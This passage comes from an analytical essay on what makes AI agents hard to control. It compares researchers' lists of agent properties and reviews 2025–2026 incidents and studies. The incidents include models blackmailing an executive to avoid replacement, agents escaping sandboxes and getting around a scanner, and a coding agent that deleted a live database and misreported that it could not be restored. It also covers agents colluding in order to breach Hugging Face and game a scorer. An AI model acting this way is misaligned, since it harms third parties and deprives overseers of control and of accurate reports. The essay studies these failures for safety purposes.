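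These factors resemble two of the four properties. A missing prohibition is a kind of underspecification, and an action that takes effect without approval is a kind of directness. The experiment also suggests that long tasks can create underspecification, because they force the agent to work from summaries. The argument for combination leaves out this link. In a further comparison, Ying and colleagues found violations in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the prohibitions and in none when it kept them. Keeping the prohibitions in the summary is therefore a simple remedy for this particular failure.

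Other experiments test single factors. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) changes one feature of a task at a time, such as whether the authorised route is blocked, so it can isolate each feature's effect but not the combined effect of two. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied several conditions across 400 scenarios and found that an explicit long-term goal did the most to make agents covertly pursue something other than their task. A long-term goal gives an agent both something to pursue and a reason to plan, so the result doesn't separate the effect of goal-directedness from that of planning.

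### Other lists

Researchers describing the same systems use different sets of properties. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Shavit and colleagues use goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Foster lists persistence, autonomy, goal-directedness and open environments. The table shows roughly where the lists overlap.

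| Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Shavit and colleagues | Foster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Part of autonomy | Part of adaptability | Choosing a method while running |
| Directness of impact | Autonomy and efficacy | Independent execution | Autonomy |
| Goal-directedness | Part of goal complexity | Part of goal complexity | Goal-directedness |
| Long-term planning | Part of goal complexity | Part of environmental complexity | Persistence |
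| No clear counterpart | Generality | Range of goals and environments | Open environments |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's main improvement is to split "directness" into autonomy and efficacy. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside control. Efficacy, which they grade from 0 to 5, depends on how much a system can change and in what surroundings. A system with limited powers in the physical world gets a 3, and so does one with moderate powers that can affect the world only through people. AlphaGo scores 3 for autonomy but 1 for efficacy, which explains better than a single score for directness why nobody worried about it.

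Foster's most useful point is that even the combination of his four properties "does not fully capture the difference" between new agents and older software. Older systems may persist, act unprompted and pursue goals, but they carry out a policy that existed before they started. A language-model agent works out a course of action after it receives the goal, using tools that nobody modelled for it in advance. Before then, testers can examine only the system that generates the plans, because the plans do not exist yet. Foster treats this difference as a matter of degree, and it is close to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. On his view, that property deserves more weight than the others.

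Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) covers a narrower question, which systems might seek power over people. His conditions are advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans towards objectives, and "strategic awareness", a reasonably accurate model of what gaining or keeping power would make possible. A superhuman chess engine lacks strategic awareness. None of the other lists requires a system to have any particular knowledge of the world, though such knowledge seems necessary for the more alarming kinds of planning.

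### Capability, generality, opacity and numbers

Raw capability is probably the most serious omission from the list by Chan and colleagues. In the controller example, one course in a million is harmful but scores best on the controller's objective. If the controller compares 1,000 courses, it has a 0.1% chance of finding a harmful one. That chance rises to 63% if it compares a million and to over 99.99% if it compares ten million. Underspecification, directness, goal-directedness and the planning horizon are the same in all three cases. Similarly, the smaller traffic controllers merged, but larger versions raised the average speed by never merging.

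Shavit and colleagues deliberately keep a system's level of performance separate from how agentic it is, which makes sense because capability can prevent failures as well as cause them. A controller that forecasts the weather well makes fewer mistakes than one that forecasts it badly, so we can't tell from capability alone whether a system will become easier or harder to control. Capability seems to do most harm when the objective is wrong and most good when it is right. It can also produce the other properties. Chan and colleagues call this emergent agency, and mention that adding "let's think step-by-step" to a prompt greatly improved language models' sequential reasoning, which helps with long tasks.

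Generality, the range of tasks and settings a system can handle, matters for a different reason. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car 4 out of 5 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only 2 for generality. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality and 4 for goal complexity when it has access to tools. Although the car scores at least as high on everything except generality, its makers know that it will drive on roads and can list much of what it may encounter there.

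If the building's owner gave the job to a general-purpose agent with access to email and the company's accounts, the agent could switch electricity suppliers, cancel the maintenance contract or tell staff to work from home on cold days. With 1,000 options at each step instead of 10, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible courses of action over twenty steps. More importantly, the owner could no longer list the kinds of damage to rule out. The cooling plant and the general-purpose agent may have the same four properties, so generality belongs on the list of properties too.

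A general-purpose agent also has to read text written by strangers. Foster points out that conventional software keeps instructions separate from data, whereas a language-model agent interprets both with the same machinery. A sentence in a supplier's invoice might therefore redirect the agent as if its owner had written it. None of the four properties covers this weakness.

Opacity lowers the share of errors that a reviewer catches, but it is not enough on its own to make a system hard to control. Nobody can read a retina model's policy from its parameters, yet a clinic can still test the model and ignore its advice. Some opacity also comes from the combination of properties. Foster notes that an agent in continuous operation acts between the moments when people look, and by the time someone notices a problem, the decisions behind it may be long past. Chan and colleagues add that understanding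 one decision is unlikely to explain a long series of them. Even a controller with perfectly readable rules could surprise its owner with a twenty-hour plan. It therefore makes sense to treat unreadable parameters as a separate aggravating factor, and the difficulty of following a long plan as an effect of planning.

Interaction among systems is a property of the group, so no list of one system's properties can include it. Suppose 1,000 buildings use the planning controller, and each moves 50 kilowatts of heating to 2 a.m., when electricity is cheapest. Together they add 50 megawatts of demand at that hour and may create a new peak, although every controller does what its owner wanted. Chan and colleagues mention evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn of failures to coordinate,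 harmful competition and collusion.

Researchers can study the effects of how a group of agents is organised separately from the properties of the individual agents. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes an experiment with groups of agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a visible leader, some had a hidden one and some had none. Because the model was always the same, the researchers could attribute differences between the groups to their organisation. A regulator who tested one agent at a time could not detect these differences.

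### Does the word "agent" hide the people responsible?

Some critics object to the whole approach. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, quoted by Chan and colleagues, wrote in 2017 that the behaviour of computer systems is "in the control of the humans that design them". They also warn of "sociotechnical blindness", the belief that AI systems came to be as they are without human intervention. On this view, calling the controller an agent encourages the owner to blame it for the ruined walls.

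Chan and colleagues agree that this mystification is a real danger, but draw the opposite conclusion. Their comparison with negligent hiring suggests that responsibility does not require full control over every action. They also want people to look beyond individual developers to causes such as economic incentives and company culture. They argue that people who define agency in a way that excludes machines will fail to notice when they are giving up their own agency.

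The example of the building mostly supports them. People left fresh air out of the objective, extended the planning horizon and removed the need for the caretaker's approval. Asking which properties a system has leads fairly directly to the people who gave it those properties. This works less well for abilities that emerge without anyone designing them, though somebody still decided to use the system. Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes. They acknowledge that, in the worst case, the blame can fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

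How ordinary people assign responsibility is a separate question, and some evidence on it supports the critics. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports experiments in which British and American participants read about an AI that made money for a user by hacking bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses.

| Who chose what | User | AI |
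|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Leaving the method open was enough to shift most of the perceived causation from the user to the AI, and letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. Some of this shift is reasonable, since a user who asks only for money has done less wrong than one who asks for a robbery. But the user's rating also fell, from 50.9 to 25.0, when the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. That drop is harder to defend, because the user had asked for exactly the same thing. The two-part description also gave more detail about what the AI did, so the word "agentic" may not have caused the drop. Still, the result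 suggests that the way people describe a system can make its user seem less responsible.

When the story included a company that had released the AI without testing its security, participants rated the company about as causal as the AI. Adding the company lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. These are opinions about one fictional crime, and a court or a real victim might judge differently. The ratings suggest that people are more likely to overlook the users who delegate a task than the companies that build the system, so a description of a harmful agent should include who gave it the task and what they left unspecified.

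## What agents in use in 2025 and 2026 show

A coding agent with access to a company's servers has all four properties to a high degree, but little public evidence shows how such systems fail. Of the 67 agents that Casper and colleagues listed at the end of 2024, only five had public information about internal safety tests, and six about external ones. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few experiments and from failures that companies or users chose to report. This evidence doesn't reliably show how often agents do the things they are sometimes seen to do.

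### Blackmail in an invented company

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, had 16 language models from several developers handle email at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. It can send emails without anyone's approval. The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the agent's assigned goal and whether the company was about to replace the agent.

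In one version with a threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Harmful behaviour practically disappeared when there was neither a conflict nor a threat, but either one alone was enough to cause it in some models.

The experiment mainly varied what the agent had to protect, which corresponds most closely to goal-directedness, and left the other properties much the same. Less directness would probably have prevented the harm, because anyone reviewing the agent's emails before they were sent would have stopped a blackmail threat.

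It is less clear why the models acted as they did. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scenario made a harmful action the agent's only way to preserve its goal. A model might choose that action because it was the obvious solution to a puzzle, even if the model had no general tendency to protect itself. Some models also justified their actions by citing the company's interests instead of their own.

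The artificial setting could also have made the models behave better. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, came across harmful behaviour while measuring something else. It had run agents through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

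*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the runs covered seven models and that the most serious action was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and did no known harm. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had taken place over four days.

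The set-up clearly contributed, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against misuse. Without internet access, none of them could have reached a real organisation. But the other five models took no such action, so the set-up doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Chance may account for some of the difference between models if some had only a few runs.

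The overall rate of 8% shows how easily a small test can miss this kind of behaviour, although it is not an estimate for any particular model. If each run had an independent 8% chance of an unsanctioned action, a tester who ran the challenge ten times would have about a 43% chance of seeing none. The tester would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### A deleted database

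In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database. It then told him he could not restore the data, which turned out to be wrong.

Lemkin's request left the method open, as requests to coding agents generally do, but he had stated the prohibition that the agent broke. This differs from the failures in the tests by Huang and colleagues, where agents broke rules that nobody had told them. There is also little sign of long-term planning, since a single command can delete a database. The agent need not have had a goal that the deletion served. It may have made a bad choice that it would not have repeated on another attempt.

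Directness mattered most here, because the agent could change the live database as easily as a practice copy. Replit responded by separating the two, which protects the data whether an unwanted change comes from a wrong goal, a forgotten instruction or an unlucky choice of words. We can't determine which of these was the cause from one user's account of one session.

### A model that kept trying

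OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and paused access when it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

In one case, the task was to improve a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions told participants to submit their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to prevent this, but after an hour the model had found a way out and published the result.

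Earlier models had failed to find a way out and given up on the submission. This comes close to a natural experiment, because the obstacle was similar and only the newer model got past it. Less persistence would probably have prevented the failure. But the newer model may also have been better at finding weaknesses, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of persistence from that of capability.

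A clear rule about whose instructions came first might also have helped. When the two instructions conflicted, the model gave a document it had read while working more authority than the person who gave it the task. A person who had to approve the submission could also have stopped it. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the new technique, and six later record-breaking submissions cited it.

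Approving each step separately would have helped less in another case. The model was working on a problem to which other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. When an automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, it found a way around the scanner and said in its comments to the user that this was what it meant to do. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve, as with the building controller's night-time settings.

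OpenAI therefore added a monitor that examines a session as a whole and can pause it. The company also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained it to remember them better. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One of the missed actions is still somewhat concerning, because the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, although the command timed out before taking effect.

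OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it concluded that other agents it was responsible for had probably broken into another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work separately and without internet access. To measure their full abilities, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests.

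Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what the agents did (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to communicate through a shared internal service and had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

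Most of the agents were looking for information about how OpenAI would score their work. They had already found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but expected the scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained this way. They attacked a company to get around this check. As far as the investigators could establish, the check did not exist, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

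An engineer who knew that the agents were pursuing a high score and how the scoring worked would have expected them to submit the answers and stop. Predicting an agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing what it believes as well as its goal. In this case, the belief came from a research paper about the test.

Clearer prohibitions would probably not have been enough. The instructions already required agents to use the specified weakness, and many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it", while another refused to take part. Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

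Removing the impossible tasks, or giving credit for reporting them, would have taken away much of the motive. Shorter runs might have helped too, since OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to join the message board. But OpenAI would have learned less from shorter runs about what the models could do.

People had several chances to intervene. Agents had exchanged messages in a similar way during training in May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing so again, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity disabled the shared service, and OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents were communicating again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity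 until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. Stopping the tests in June until someone understood the messages would plausibly have prevented the attack.

The incident also bears on an earlier dispute about whether agents with many different goals will seek the same instrumental ones, such as acquiring resources and surviving. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 66 showed an interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for many purposes. This figure comes from an automatic classification that the investigators did not check in detail. But some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results could help others. The agents' behaviour therefore fits the prediction about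 resources better than the one about survival.

The other dispute is about inconsistency, which Sohl-Dickstein preferred in models partly because an unwanted goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies. During the main part of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board took part, but they were not independent, since each could read what the others were doing. Communication may lead agents to coordinate their misbehaviour, even if each would have been erratic alone.

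### The system or its set-up

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

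If those results hold up, ordinary users face a much smaller risk than the incident suggests. But the same report contains evidence that the fault lay in the agents' training as well as in the test. A better sandbox would have contained the agents but would not have changed what they had learned. During the research model's training, agents had sometimes earned reward by copying hidden answers or using infrastructure that was not meant for them, and both behaviours became more common as training went on.

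Blame for an accident can't be split between the model and the set-up as shares of a fixed total, because changing either can be enough to prevent it. The five models that behaved acceptably in the AI Security Institute's challenge did so under the same permissive conditions as Mythos 5, which suggests that the model matters. The large drop that OpenAI measured with different instructions is evidence that the set-up matters too. Changing the set-up is usually the quicker way to prevent the next accident, but the model's tendencies matter more for predicting what it will do in a situation nobody has arranged.

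Sceptics can reasonably object to words such as "rogue". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, and was fairly cautious about it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct of the agents in the British tests "genie behavior", which suggests that they did what was asked in a way that nobody wanted. Uuk and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that the study of AI scheming may repeat the mistakes of the 1970s, when scientists read too much into apes' use of language.

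These objections seem right about motive. As far as anyone can tell, the agents were trying to pass a test, and their reported behaviour can be explained without hatred of people or a plan to take power. But the objections do little to reduce the problem of control, because Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder whatever its purpose. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it may be the last.

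Neither side can draw on a complete investigation. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they believed that OpenAI had left out nothing important except where they said so. There was so much material that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They found no sign that Sol had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what a fuller inquiry would cover, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause.

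A developer can also decline to release a model, which keeps it away from customers' systems even if nobody understands why it oversteps. But this protects outsiders only if the developer's own tests are secure. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Grading the evidence

Uuk and colleagues examined more systematically whether AI systems could escape their developers' control. They defined loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and focused on systems that seek power. They identified eight relevant properties from earlier accounts of how developers might lose control, then assessed 19 studies, some of which provided evidence on more than one property.

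Three of the researchers independently rated each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the study measures the property it is meant to measure. Content validity is whether it covers all the important aspects of that property. External validity is whether its findings would hold in other conditions, especially real use. The researchers rated each kind "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating was final.

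Evidence counted as speculative if it received even one "insufficient" score. Otherwise, mostly "caution" scores made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on which way the findings pointed, and mostly "reasonable" scores made it highly plausible or highly implausible. For example, the study by Lynch and colleagues scored "reasonable" on construct validity for agency and "caution" on the other two questions, so it counted as weak evidence that models have agency.

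The researchers combined these judgements for each property, then worked out how the verdict might change with stricter or more lenient scoring.

| Property | Assessments | Verdict | With stricter scoring | With more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself elsewhere) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
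| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
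| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

They conclude overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. They did not calculate this verdict from a model of how the properties combine, because no tested model of that kind exists.

External validity was the weakest point, and none of the 25 assessments earned a "reasonable" score for it. Many of the studies used artificial crises, strong prompting or only a few models. Better research can correct some of this, but Uuk and colleagues think there may be a limit, because responsible researchers can't test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions.

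The cautious verdict also reflects weak content validity, which was nearly as poor as external validity, with one "reasonable" score in 25. The study that earned that score provided evidence against situational awareness and was the only one to reach a strong judgement in either direction. Because two "reasonable" scores out of three are enough for a strong judgement, broader tests could strengthen the evidence even if realistic ones remain too dangerous to run.

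Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, so their selection probably includes too many striking positive results, and they point out that even this selection supported only weak conclusions. But the studies cover models released up to mid-2025, and some of the verdicts already look dated. Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness, which includes recognising a test, as weakly implausible, but later measurements by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues confirmed that leading models can often recognise tests.

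The Hugging Face incident also happened too late to be included in the assessment. Unlike the 19 studies, it involved a real company and a situation that nobody had designed to provoke an attack. However, it has no comparison group, and the models were running without their usual safeguards. Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic tests, along with monitoring and incident reporting after release. They warn that monitoring can't be enough, because people might be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace them to their source or recover from them.
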